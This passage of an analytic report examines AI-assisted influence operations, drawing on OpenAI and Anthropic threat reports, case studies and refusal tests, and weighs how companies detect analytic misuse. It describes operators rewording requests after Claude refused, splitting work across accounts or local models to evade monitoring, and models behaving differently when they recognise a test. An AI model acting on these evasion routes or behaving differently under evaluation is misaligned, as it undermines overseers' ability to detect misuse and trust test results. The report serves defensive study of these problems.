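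Later evidence can change a rating. In 2024, OpenAI gave a Three to a Russian operation that seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to post material on the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Two in October 2025. The Chinese comments on TikTok and X got a low Three only assuming that the likes and views were real. That assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments for a video that displayed 199.

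### Getting past an editor

None of the first five operations that OpenAI reported, in May 2024, scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October 2026, OpenAI had reported three operations that scored Four and one that scored Five. The operators had got their stories into the news, though they hadn't become much better at social media.

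The Facebook posts about the alleged cult leader, for example, typically got fewer than ten reactions each. OpenAI gave that operation a low Four because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. A Russian operation in Africa also got articles published, under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

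Chinese operators have used this method too. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that one had placed long articles criticising the United States in mainstream Latin American outlets. It was the first time OpenAI had seen a Chinese operator do this in the region.

The two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went further. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports ratings of 4 and 5. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under invented names, and the Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had put in Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the Russians impersonated government officials, tricked schools into holding events for use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and planted invented stories in legitimate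 media.

Content probably matters more in articles placed with news outlets than in social media posts, because an editor may read an article before publishing it. A fluent opinion piece written by a model could therefore help an operator more than fifty tweets. The operator also has to find outlets that accept articles from strangers, and help with that is analytic, though not very difficult. Some operators may pay for publication instead. Rybar's list of services, which a user asked ChatGPT to translate, included paid publications in French-language media.

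A Four doesn't necessarily mean that many people read the article. Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers, but its network got a Three because OpenAI didn't see mainstream media repeat its material. The scale can therefore rank an article on a little-read regional website above a tweet with 150,000 views.

The higher ratings are also hard to attribute to AI models, because people did much of the Russian centre's work. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers the campaigns' effect on public opinion an open question.

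### The price of a fake account

Fake accounts are generally cheap, which suggests that operators don't lack them. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), Cambridge researchers including Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek tracked what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message, across hundreds of platforms and nearly every country. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 for an American phone number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one. Australian and Japanese numbers cost much more, at $3.24 and $4.93.

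At those prices, an operator could verify a thousand American accounts for $260. The researchers found that prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by 12% and 15% in the month before national elections. Both apps can reveal a number's country, so an operator who wants to look local needs local numbers. But a 15% increase on a few cents won't stop an operator with a budget.

This is only the price of opening an account. The account starts without followers, and the platform may remove it before it gets any. Some operators seem to get around this by taking over old accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI described an old account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 and then stayed silent until mid-2024, a pattern typical of compromised and reused accounts.

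An operator without followers can try to reach an audience by commenting under popular posts. The Philippine marketing company generated several hundred comments for one news post, which received about 23,000 comments in total. Of the company's comments that OpenAI found, most got no replies, likes or shares, and none got more than nine.

The Chinese user who had asked for help against Japan's prime minister reported similar results. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The user also had an incentive to make the figures look good.

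Simple analysis didn't noticeably help operators with this problem. The Chinese group that asked ChatGPT for the best posting times and for code to collect follower lists still got a Two, and most of its posts on X got few or no likes. Another Chinese group that asked how to gain followers also got a Two, and often only its own accounts replied to its posts. Neither group is known to have used a good network map, so these cases are weak evidence about more sophisticated analysis.

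### Who saw the Internet Research Agency's posts

The best study of an operation's actual audience found that its posts mostly reached people already on its side. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign. With the participants' permission, they collected the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed and looked for any from foreign influence accounts, mainly those of Russia's Internet Research Agency.

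In the last month of the campaign, participants could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Just 1% of users accounted for most of the exposure. The researchers found no sign that exposure changed attitudes, polarisation or voting.

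Distribution was therefore only part of the problem. The researchers estimated that up to 32 million Americans could have seen the posts on Twitter, but another post against Hillary Clinton would do little to change a strong Republican's views. With better analysis, the operation might have aimed the posts at undecided voters, though those voters would still have had to follow the accounts, or someone who shared their posts, to see them.

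The study doesn't show that the whole Russian campaign failed. It didn't cover Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. It also measured potential exposure rather than actual reading, and its survey of 1,500 people could have missed a small effect that mattered in a close election.

### Doppelganger

The Russian campaign Doppelganger had plenty of content and a good deal of analysis but achieved little. Starting in 2022, it published articles on copies of real news sites, including those of *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*, and used fake accounts and ads to spread the links. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, ran much of the campaign.

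In September 2024, a group of European news organisations reported on a large leak of the company's internal files. The company claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, along with thousands of videos, memes and graphics. Like the reports that Chinese and Russian operators asked ChatGPT to polish, these figures were meant to impress the people paying for the work.

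The company also did something close to ranking influencers. According to an FBI affidavit from the same month, it kept a list of more than 2,800 influential people in 81 countries, including politicians, journalists, academics and comedians, and another of more than 1,900 "anti-influencers", whom it considered hostile to Russia. The lists evidently didn't give it access to these people's audiences.

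Disinformation historian Thomas Rid argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the company had greatly exaggerated its success. He found that it collected Western news reports and official warnings about Doppelganger and presented them to clients as proof of impact. In his view, the people who exposed the campaign gave it much of its publicity.

Advertising gave it more direct reach. CheckFirst, Reset Tech and AI Forensics estimated in *Influence by Design* (2025) that the company had placed at least 8,000 political ads on Facebook between August 2023 and October 2024. The ads cost about $338,000 and produced about 123,000 clicks, or roughly $2.75 per click. A click on a fake article doesn't mean the reader changed their opinion. But the figures show that the company could buy distribution even while it was under EU sanctions, and that Facebook could have stopped it by refusing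 the money.

### Tenet Media

The strongest evidence that influence operations don't always fail comes from those that used influencers with real followers. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending almost $10 million to a company in Tennessee. The indictment didn't name the company, but the description matched Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known right-wing commentators such as Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson.

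According to prosecutors, the commentators believed the money came from a wealthy European investor, who didn't exist. One contract paid $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Another paid $100,000 per video. One of the company's founders warned that ads and sponsors would be very unlikely to cover such fees.

Tenet Media posted nearly 2,000 videos, which had more than 16 million YouTube views by the time of the indictment. That is far more than most of the operations in the AI companies' reports achieved, but it averages only about 8,000 views per video, at roughly 60 cents per view. The commentators' own channels had millions of subscribers, who evidently didn't all follow them to Tenet.

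Money seems to have mattered more than choosing the right creators. Anyone who followed American politics online could have listed the same names in an afternoon, without calculating betweenness centrality. One of the creators had more than a million subscribers, so he was easy to find, but it was hard to persuade him to make videos for an unknown company. Selection would matter more for an operator with $50,000, who could afford only little-known creators.

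Operators have also tried to recruit influencers without paying them. In June 2026, OpenAI described Chinese operators who posed as immigrants in the United States and asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber. They wanted him to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's failings. OpenAI said the tactic appeared to be new, but found no meaningful breakout from the campaign as a whole. This failure is consistent with the idea that finding the right person is easier than recruiting them, but one attempt doesn't prove that payment is necessary.

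The charges are limited as proof because they are allegations, and they may never be tested at trial because both RT employees were in Russia. Prosecutors didn't charge the commentators, who said they had been deceived and had controlled their own content. If that is right, many of the videos were similar to what they would have made anyway, and the Russian money mainly paid for more of them.

### Romania's annulled election

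TikTok promotion appeared to help Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, win the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He received about 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him in single figures until shortly before. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. It cited manipulation of voters, preferential treatment on social media and undeclared funding for a campaign on which Georgescu had reported spending nothing.

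According to intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified that week, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one supporter paid TikTok users $381,000 in a month. A separate campaign had used a commercial influencer marketplace to recruit more than 100 influencers, who had about eight million followers between them.

Many of those influencers didn't mention Georgescu. They read from scripts about the qualities of a good president, and other users filled the comments with his name. The investigative outlet Snoop later reported that Romania's tax authority had traced the payment for this campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party denied that it had meant to promote Georgescu. If Snoop's account is correct, whoever filled the comments didn't need to select or pay those influencers, because a rival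 party already had.

The case shows that an operator may have little need for an AI model to choose messengers. The marketplace already matched influencers to cosmetics and political campaigns. An operator with money could buy selection and distribution together, so an AI company's refusal to rank influencers would have made no obvious difference.

Romanian police arrested the TikTok donor in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu and others over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment, and Georgescu denied the allegation. A conviction in either case would not show how many votes the promotion won. The evidence that Russia directed the TikTok campaign is also weaker than much of the early coverage suggested.

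The promotion clearly found a receptive audience. Romania held the election again in May 2025 and barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, a fellow nationalist backed by Georgescu, won about 41% of the first-round vote but lost the run-off. Some of that support may have come from the earlier campaign or from anger at the annulment. But a few weeks of TikTok videos can't easily explain a share that large, so many voters were probably ready to support such a candidate before the paid promotion began.

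### Operations aimed at a few people

An operation with a narrow aim can succeed with almost no reach. The difficult parts are finding out who will make the relevant decision, what might influence them and whom they trust, which is mostly analysis.

The Emirati operation is the clearest example among Anthropic's cases. Anthropic gave it a Three for its activity across several social media platforms, so the rating reflects almost nothing of the personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament or the testimony written for the United Nations. Anthropic said a higher category would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy, which it couldn't confirm. A member of the Parliament who quietly changed her mind would not have drawn public attention.

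OpenAI faced the same difficulty with the Chinese group that posed as consultants. In June 2025, it rated the group's public posts a low Two, but said it had too little evidence to rate the group's covert approaches to individuals. These included translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, and a letter to a US senator about a nomination. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group had sent any of them.

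A similar group described in OpenAI's February 2026 report wrote to state officials and policy analysts in the United States, offering paid consulting work. One user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and had ChatGPT personalise the email. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone replied. If nobody did, the problem was probably a lack of trust, because the group knew whom to contact and had some information about their careers. Research on a target may be necessary for this kind of operation but not sufficient.

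The evidence of success is better for harassment. The Chinese user linked to law enforcement described a campaign against Hui Bo, a government critic with about 11,000 followers on X. The operators said they had posted abuse to provoke him into arguing, reported his replies thousands of times, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they had filed the reports, but when it checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up the imitations first.

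Other reports from the same user claimed that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI thinks people should take these claims seriously, given how much physical and psychological pressure the user described. The same organisation's mass posting almost always failed. It seems to have done more harm when it targeted one person and learned what would provoke or frighten them.

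Even here, the operators needed more than analysis. They had hundreds of staff, thousands of accounts and, inside China, police who could visit a critic's family. An operator without those advantages might learn a lot about a dissident but be unable to act on it. But a foreign embassy, a rich company or a police force usually has some power over people already, and may lack the knowledge of where to use it.

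Researchers could study narrow operations better by talking to their targets. They could ask the 18 European legislators whether unfamiliar human rights groups had contacted them and whether they had used any material those groups sent. They could also measure how much dissidents' posting changed after a campaign against them, and compare that with the change among similar dissidents who weren't targeted. Until someone does this, we know far more about operations that sought a large audience and failed to reach it than about those aimed at only a few people.

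## Whether companies can detect analytic misuse

AI companies catch influence operations, sometimes before the public sees them, but mostly because the operators do other incriminating things on the same account, such as running fake personas, uploading strategy documents or mentioning who employs them. An operator who asks only for analysis leaves investigators much less evidence, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of how often it would catch one.

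### Why analysis leaves less evidence

As the farm subsidy example showed, a request to identify well-connected accounts looks the same whether it comes from a marketer, a researcher or an operator. Even a better-trained model couldn't tell from the request alone which of them sent it.

Ordinary political use also involves a lot of analysis. Around the 2024 American election, Anthropic found that in about two thirds of election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain political systems, policies and events, or to analyse political data such as voting patterns. A filter for political analysis would therefore flag most legitimate users.

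Investigators can search for the finished text of propaganda. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly, and a Telegram post from the Moldovan operation with about 2,000 views. A match confirms that the user published the material and shows where. But a ranked list of influencers usually stays in a spreadsheet. If the operator acts on it, outsiders see only that certain people received messages, which could have happened with many different lists or without one.

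Provenance markers, which identify AI-generated material, have the same limitation. An operator who takes a model's advice about whom to contact, then writes the message by hand, publishes nothing that could carry a marker. OpenAI suggests social media companies could use the markers when deciding which civic content to recommend, though it doesn't consider them a complete solution.

### How Anthropic found the nine operations

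The September 2026 cases are the best public record of how an AI company finds influence operations. Anthropic says where each lead came from and describes some of the evidence. It doesn't reveal exactly what its automated systems look for, so the clues in the last column may not be what triggered the investigations.

| Operation | Source of the lead | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
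| Radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Reporting on the station and the people involved |
| French advertising agency | Investigations in the region | Near-identical articles on several sites within three minutes |
| Malaysian election platform | Internal detection | Marketing documents, controls for fake accounts |
| Russian state media desks | Internal detection | Published text that matched Claude's output |
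| Iranian institutions | Internal investigation | Users' own statements, official branding on documents |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | A program named "fake_news_3.py", fixed batches of stories |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Internal investigation | The same playbook in every workspace |
| Fake grassroots posts, Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of exactly 50 tweets from one template |
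| Emirati operation | Internal investigation | One mission file reused across hundreds of sessions |

Anthropic found seven of the nine operations through its own work, which is a decent record. It learned of the other two from outside tips. One came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own service. But nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed, and the company says it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

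Almost all of the evidence in the table concerns fake accounts, published text or the user's identity. Anthropic says its systems are also trained to detect signals from campaign planning and target selection, but it gives no figures for how well this works. In the published cases, the analysis never appeared alone. The Emirati user who compiled files on European lawmakers, for example, was also running about 300 fake influencer accounts. If the user had asked only for the files, Anthropic might still have objected on privacy grounds, but it would have had far less reason to suspect an influence operation.

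### Documents, instructions and careless users

Operators often tell the model who they are and what they are doing because they want useful answers. The operator in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The Iranian users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institutions they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic checked these statements against branded document footers and public information about the people involved.

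Uploaded documents can reveal more. In June 2026, OpenAI described users who uploaded a report on their strategy for influencing public opinion and creating accounts that platforms wouldn't detect. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports about backup accounts and ways to hide coordination. A member of another group called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. That group's vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the group belonged to.

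Reused instructions can also reveal what a request is for. An operator who runs the same task hundreds of times saves the explanation in a file that the model reads at the start of each session, to avoid repeating it. The Emirati user's file described "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" against the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. A request to profile a journalist may look ordinary by itself, but not alongside that file. The exiled opposition's network similarly kept banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection in shared memory files.

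Automation therefore gives a company more context as well as more misuse to deal with. Anthropic says it turned the patterns from these cases into new automated detections. These should work well against an operator who returns with the same files and habits, but less well against one who changes them.

Some of the other signals are weak. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an Iranian dissident would need a VPN just as much as a propaganda official would. The operators in OpenAI's June cases wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for English text, but exporters and students do that too. These signals may help confirm a suspicion, but it would be unfair to base one on them.

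Companies have an advantage when they can see an operation while it is being built, but they don't always catch it that early. Anthropic banned the user building S2T's surveillance platform during the pilot stage, but Claude had already completed roughly 100 batches of headlines for the Bangladeshi operator, and the French agency had already published thousands of articles. Anthropic calls the French case an early disruption because the sites had not yet built an audience, but Claude had already done a lot of the work. Delay matters more with analysis, because an operator can use a target list as soon as it is finished.

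### Rewording after a refusal

The Malaysian platform posed as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. This was a fairly good disguise, because companies that expose influence operations also track fake accounts and study which communities they target. But the platform also let customers set how many artificial views a politician should receive, which has no obvious defensive use.

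Claude fully or partly refused some of the requests. It recognised one document as material for political defamation and objected to language that suggested a psychological operation. According to Anthropic, the operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

A similar case in the Central African Republic involved analysis more directly. The operator wanted Claude to help score staff at the radio station, partly on their politics. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and carried on scoring. A scoring system works just as well if its "loyalty" column is renamed "editorial alignment", whereas a false dossier about a named politician is still defamatory under another title.

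In the published cases, models seem to have refused openly hostile requests more readily than analytic ones. In the operation that targeted Uyghurs in Syria, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale, but it did match people's identities across platforms, map networks and score potential informants. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. When a user asked for a system to monitor online opinion and "key persons", ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data, but no ideas for collecting it. This pattern could be misleading, because the cases are few and the companies did not have to list every refusal.

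Rewording can also help investigators. If an account is refused and then repeats the request without the suspicious words, the company has evidence that it wouldn't have had from the second version alone. However, honest people also reword requests. A charity worker who is refused help to "target" residents may well try "reach" instead. Rewording therefore justifies reviewing the rest of the account, but it is weak grounds for closing it.

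### What the refusal tests measure

In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 made at most about one mistake on the 600 single election requests. In the longer simulated influence operations, Opus 4.7 failed to respond appropriately 6% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 failed 10% of the time.

These failure rates are less reassuring than they look because an operator can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). With a 6% chance per attempt, it would be 46%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a tactic once will probably refuse it again. But an operator can also learn from each refusal, as the Malaysian operator did.

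Newer results are mixed. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced multi-turn election tests, and Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses on them than Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 handled harmful requests less well through the programming interface without safety instructions than on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds them. The gap is a problem because operators who automate their work, like the one in Bangladesh, tend to use the programming interface.

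Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model was less reliable than Opus 5 at refusing in multi-turn tests on influence operations, and that it also did worse on tracking and surveillance. Its election integrity results were slightly lower, but within the margin of error. With reduced safety training, Opus 5.5 was better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert campaign.

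None of these tests isolates analytic requests. Anthropic's examples of harmful election requests involve misinformation, and it describes the multi-turn tests in terms of fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification. The test of autonomous campaigns includes planning and choosing audiences, but its score doesn't separate them from the other tasks. The tracking and surveillance tests are probably closest, since they deal with analysing people, but a model could do well on them and still rank influencers for anyone who asked.

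Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped some choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Those audits covered the models' general behaviour, not influence operations. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

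Testing whether a company can detect analytic misuse would require whole account histories, because a single request for a ranked list could be either legitimate or misuse. Testers could put the same request into two histories, one from an organ donation researcher and one from someone who runs thirty fake farmer personas, and check whether the company's monitoring flagged only the second account.

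### False alarms in a million conversations

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Anthropic found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million conversations, it would catch 19 of the 20 violations. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,980 conversations, which is about 10,000. More generally, if *p* is the share of conversations that break the rules, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent conversations that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

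*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows the result for three detectors that all catch 95% of violations.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of innocent conversations | 19 | About 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Flags 0.01% of innocent conversations | 19 | About 100 | 16% |
| Flags 1%, but checks only election conversations | 19 | About 51 | 27% |

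If staff needed five minutes to review each alarm, the first detector would create about 835 hours of work per million conversations and the second about ten. Even with the second, staff would review about five innocent conversations for every real violation. For half the alarms to be real, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 53,000 innocent conversations.

The third detector does best because it checks only conversations about elections or voting. These made up about 0.51% of American conversations in Anthropic's sample, so it has only about 5,100 to check in each million, assuming it can identify them perfectly. The advantage shrinks when more people talk about politics. On Election Day, according to Anthropic, the share on Claude.ai rose to more than 5%. At that level, the third detector would produce about 500 false alarms per million conversations. If violations stayed at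 20 per million, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

Analytic requests often have no such topic to filter by. A user who asks which accounts connect two communities may never mention an election, and the communities could be interested in farm subsidies or gardening. A detector for analytic misuse would have to check many more conversations, putting it closer to the first row.

The 0.002% figure is an indirect measure of influence operations. Anthropic was counting breaches of its election rules, which include one-off requests for false voting information unrelated to any organised campaign. The count would also leave out operations that don't concern elections, such as the Emirati one. If the figure came from about five conversations in the sample of 250,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 47 in a million because of sampling error alone. The count also includes only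 violations that Anthropic recognised, so it wouldn't include an operator's innocent-looking request.

Companies do sometimes accept false alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5's safeguards, tuned cautiously for areas such as cybersecurity, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The consequence was mild, since a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but says its cyber safeguards would still block some harmless work because the model was so capable. Blocking harmless requests is easier to justify when the aim is to prevent cyberattacks than when it is to stop someone from compiling a list of popular farmers.

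### Judging accounts instead of conversations

A company can reduce false alarms by waiting for several signals from the same account. Suppose a weak detector flags half of an operator's conversations and 1% of everyone else's. It would be useless for judging single conversations. But if staff review only accounts with at least three flags in ten conversations, they would catch about 94.5% of operators and only about 0.011% of innocent users. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could go from results worse than the first row of the table to results like the second without a better detector.

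The calculation assumes that flags on innocent users are independent, but for analysts they usually aren't. A researcher who maps political networks for a living will ask similar questions every day, so if one of her conversations looks suspicious, the other nine probably do too. Account-level monitoring is good at clearing people who made one odd request, but much worse at clearing people whose honest work resembles an operation, such as journalists who investigate fake accounts. A company would most want to avoid banning this second group.

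Operators can also divide their work among accounts. The one in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic saw others mask their connections or reach Claude through third-party services. Anthropic still caught the Bangladeshi operator, whose program sent requests in a fixed format. A person who used a different account to request each target list would leave no such pattern.

### The privacy cost

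To judge an account by its history, a company has to keep that history and connect its parts. A few weeks of history might include a user's opinion of the government, a draft letter to a trade union and a question about a medical diagnosis. Most of this has nothing to do with influence operations, but a reviewer may see it while investigating the account.

Anthropic's policy restricts customers from monitoring people's communications and associations without consent. Anthropic's monitoring of its own users is different, because they accept its terms and the company is looking for misuse of its own product. But the comparison shows a drawback of monitoring more accounts instead of refusing requests. Refusals annoy users, but monitoring can require a stranger to read their conversations.

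False positives harm some users more than others. A dissident who hides her location, discusses a hostile government and asks which foreign journalists might help her could resemble an influence operator in several ways, and she has the most to lose if somebody mishandles her conversations. A mistake can also spread beyond one company, because Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with industry partners and, where appropriate, with authorities.

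Investigations also expose the data of people who never used the model. For instance, the exiled opposition's network used Claude to profile people inside Iran from their messages. Anthropic's staff presumably had to examine at least some of this material to understand the operation. That was probably worthwhile, because the alternative was to let the profiling continue, but it meant more strangers handled the victims' data.

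Some methods are less intrusive. For its 2024 election figures, Anthropic used Clio, which summarises conversations and groups them by topic so that analysts can study general patterns without reading individual chats. Clio can help analysts notice when many accounts are making the same unusual request, but it can't establish whether a particular user is a researcher or an operator, so somebody eventually has to look at the account. The number of false alarms therefore largely determines how much reviewers intrude on users' privacy, as well as how much work they have. Reviewing about 100 innocent conversations in every million is a modest intrusion, but reviewing 10,000 to find 19 violations would be hard to justify.

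### Work that the company never sees

Monitoring covers only what passes through the company's own model. In the Syrian case, for example, the operator collected messages from WhatsApp and Telegram with separate tools, then used Claude to analyse them.

A company can't monitor an operator who runs the analysis locally on an open-weight model. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that the Chinese operators it had caught were using American AI to attack American AI, even though Chinese strategy documents emphasised locally run Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't tell why. If more careful operators already work locally, the published cases overrepresent careless ones, and a detection method that relies on operators naming their own employer will seem more effective than it is.

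Tips from outside can fill some of the gap. OpenAI's warning about the Kenyan operator helped Anthropic because the person was using both companies' models. Nobody can send such a warning about a model running on a private computer, so the evidence has to come from social media companies, journalists or the people who receive the messages. If the operator writes privately to each of forty officials, the only source may be an official who becomes suspicious and tells somebody.

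## How a rule would treat each kind of analytic help

A company often has to apply a rule on analysis without knowing the purpose of a request. Of the six requests below, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about the one from a campaign that wants to match voters to messages. For several of the others, their rules depend on details that the user has no reason to mention.

### Six requests under three rules

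Suppose a model receives these requests:

- A health department asks which community leaders in a city should carry information about a vaccine.
- An election campaign uploads its voter file and asks who should get which of three messages.
- A nonprofit asks for a map of 600 accounts that it suspects are bots.
- A public relations firm wants to rank political commentators, whom it plans to pay without disclosing the payments.
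- A consultancy wants to divide a foreign electorate by religious grievance.
- A client asks for profiles of twelve named legislators.

The table compares the two companies' current rules with a hypothetical, stricter function-based rule. Under that rule, no one could use the model to choose, rank or profile people, individually or in groups, for a message that promotes a candidate, party, issue or position. The rule combines two that Anthropic has dropped. Its list of subjects comes from Anthropic's June 2024 ban on political advocacy, and the idea of restricting how recipients are chosen comes from the 2025 targeting clause that Rijo quotes.

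| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders for vaccine information | Unclear: not campaigning, but may classify people by social behaviour | Allowed if the sponsor is open; scoring named people may need notice or consent | Forbidden: promotes a position |
| Voters matched to messages | Forbidden explicitly | Allowed if the campaign is open and its data lawful | Forbidden |
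| Suspected bot network | Probably allowed: no campaign message | Probably allowed, especially as journalism or authorised security research | Allowed: no message |
| Commentators for secret payment | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden as concealed sponsorship | Forbidden |
| Electorate by religious grievance | Forbidden if it infers individuals' religion or matches groups to messages | No clear answer if the sponsor is open and the data aggregated | Forbidden once a message is involved |
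| Profiles of legislators | Forbidden as profiling, though users may summarise public records | Depends on the data and the purpose | Forbidden once a message is involved |

All three rules forbid helping the public relations firm if it says the payments will be secret. If the firm asks only for the thirty commentators whose followers care most about rents, OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to object. The stricter rule would apply as soon as the firm mentioned a position on rents, but a careful firm could leave that out too.

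Anthropic's ban on hidden sponsors has no exception for good causes. If the health department paid a football coach to recommend the vaccine and asked him not to mention the money, it would break the same clause as the public relations firm. If the coach says who asked him, Anthropic's rule permits the work, but the stricter rule still forbids it.

Anthropic's answer for the election campaign also varies by country. Anthropic bars users from breaking their jurisdiction's laws and from violating legally defined privacy rights. A party in the European Union that used personal data to target online ads without consent would therefore break Anthropic's policy, even though the policy no longer mentions targeting. An American party that did the same would not break the policy for that reason.

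OpenAI's privacy rule is hard to apply to the bot network because it covers classifying "individuals" by their social behaviour. A bot isn't an individual, so the nonprofit can't know whether the rule applies until it has done the analysis. If 40 of the 600 accounts turn out to belong to real enthusiasts, the nonprofit has classified 40 people. Anthropic exempts journalism, content moderation and authorised security research, but doesn't explain who would authorise a group of volunteers. It also bars unmasking pseudonymous people in order to harm them, and whoever runs the bots might well call exposure harm.

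The consultancy is the most worrying user under Anthropic's rule. OpenAI bans foreign election interference and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, so it has several grounds for refusing. Anthropic bans religious discrimination, and products that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions. Working out which districts are angriest about a church closure doesn't clearly fall under either ban, and Anthropic's section on surveillance exempts aggregated analysis. Its policy has no specific clause on foreign campaigns, and its clause on illegal activity refers to laws "in your jurisdiction", so a ban in the voters' country might not count. The Malaysian platform targeted similar divisions, but it also ran a thousand fake accounts, which gave Anthropic a much simpler reason to act, and a more careful consultancy would leave the fake accounts to another firm.

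Whether the policies allow profiles of the legislators depends largely on what the profiles contain. OpenAI lets campaigns summarise public records, so a list of how the twelve voted on farm subsidies should be allowed. An estimate of which legislators fear losing their seats is closer to the profiling that OpenAI forbids, and OpenAI also bans lobbying, if that is the client's purpose. Anthropic bars collecting non-public contact details without permission and compiling dossiers intended to intimidate, but no clause in its policy clearly covers a profile of which arguments a legislator finds persuasive.

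Enforcing the stricter rule would also require checking many more conversations. In its sample from before the midterms, Anthropic found that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A rule covering every issue and position would apply to roughly eleven times as many conversations as one covering only elections.

### Possible dividing lines

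A drafter could restrict analysis of individuals and permit analysis of groups, as Anthropic's old targeting clause arguably did. That would stop the campaign from using its voter file this way, but it would not stop the consultancy, which only needs to analyse groups. Groups can also be very small. If a campaign divides 60,000 voters by 30 neighbourhoods, five age bands, four religions and whether they own their homes, it gets 1,200 groups with an average of 50 voters, and some would contain a single household. A minimum group size would fix that, but a campaign could still target by party alone, which produced all the benefit of targeting in Tappin's experiments.

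A rule could also protect private people and allow analysis of public figures. This would protect activists like those the exiled Iranian opposition profiled, while letting voters and reporters study how legislators behave in office. But the Emirati user's files were mostly about public figures, so the rule would permit one of the most troubling cases. The distinction is also hard to apply to community leaders, such as an imam with a congregation of 300 who may be well known in his neighborhood but unknown elsewhere.

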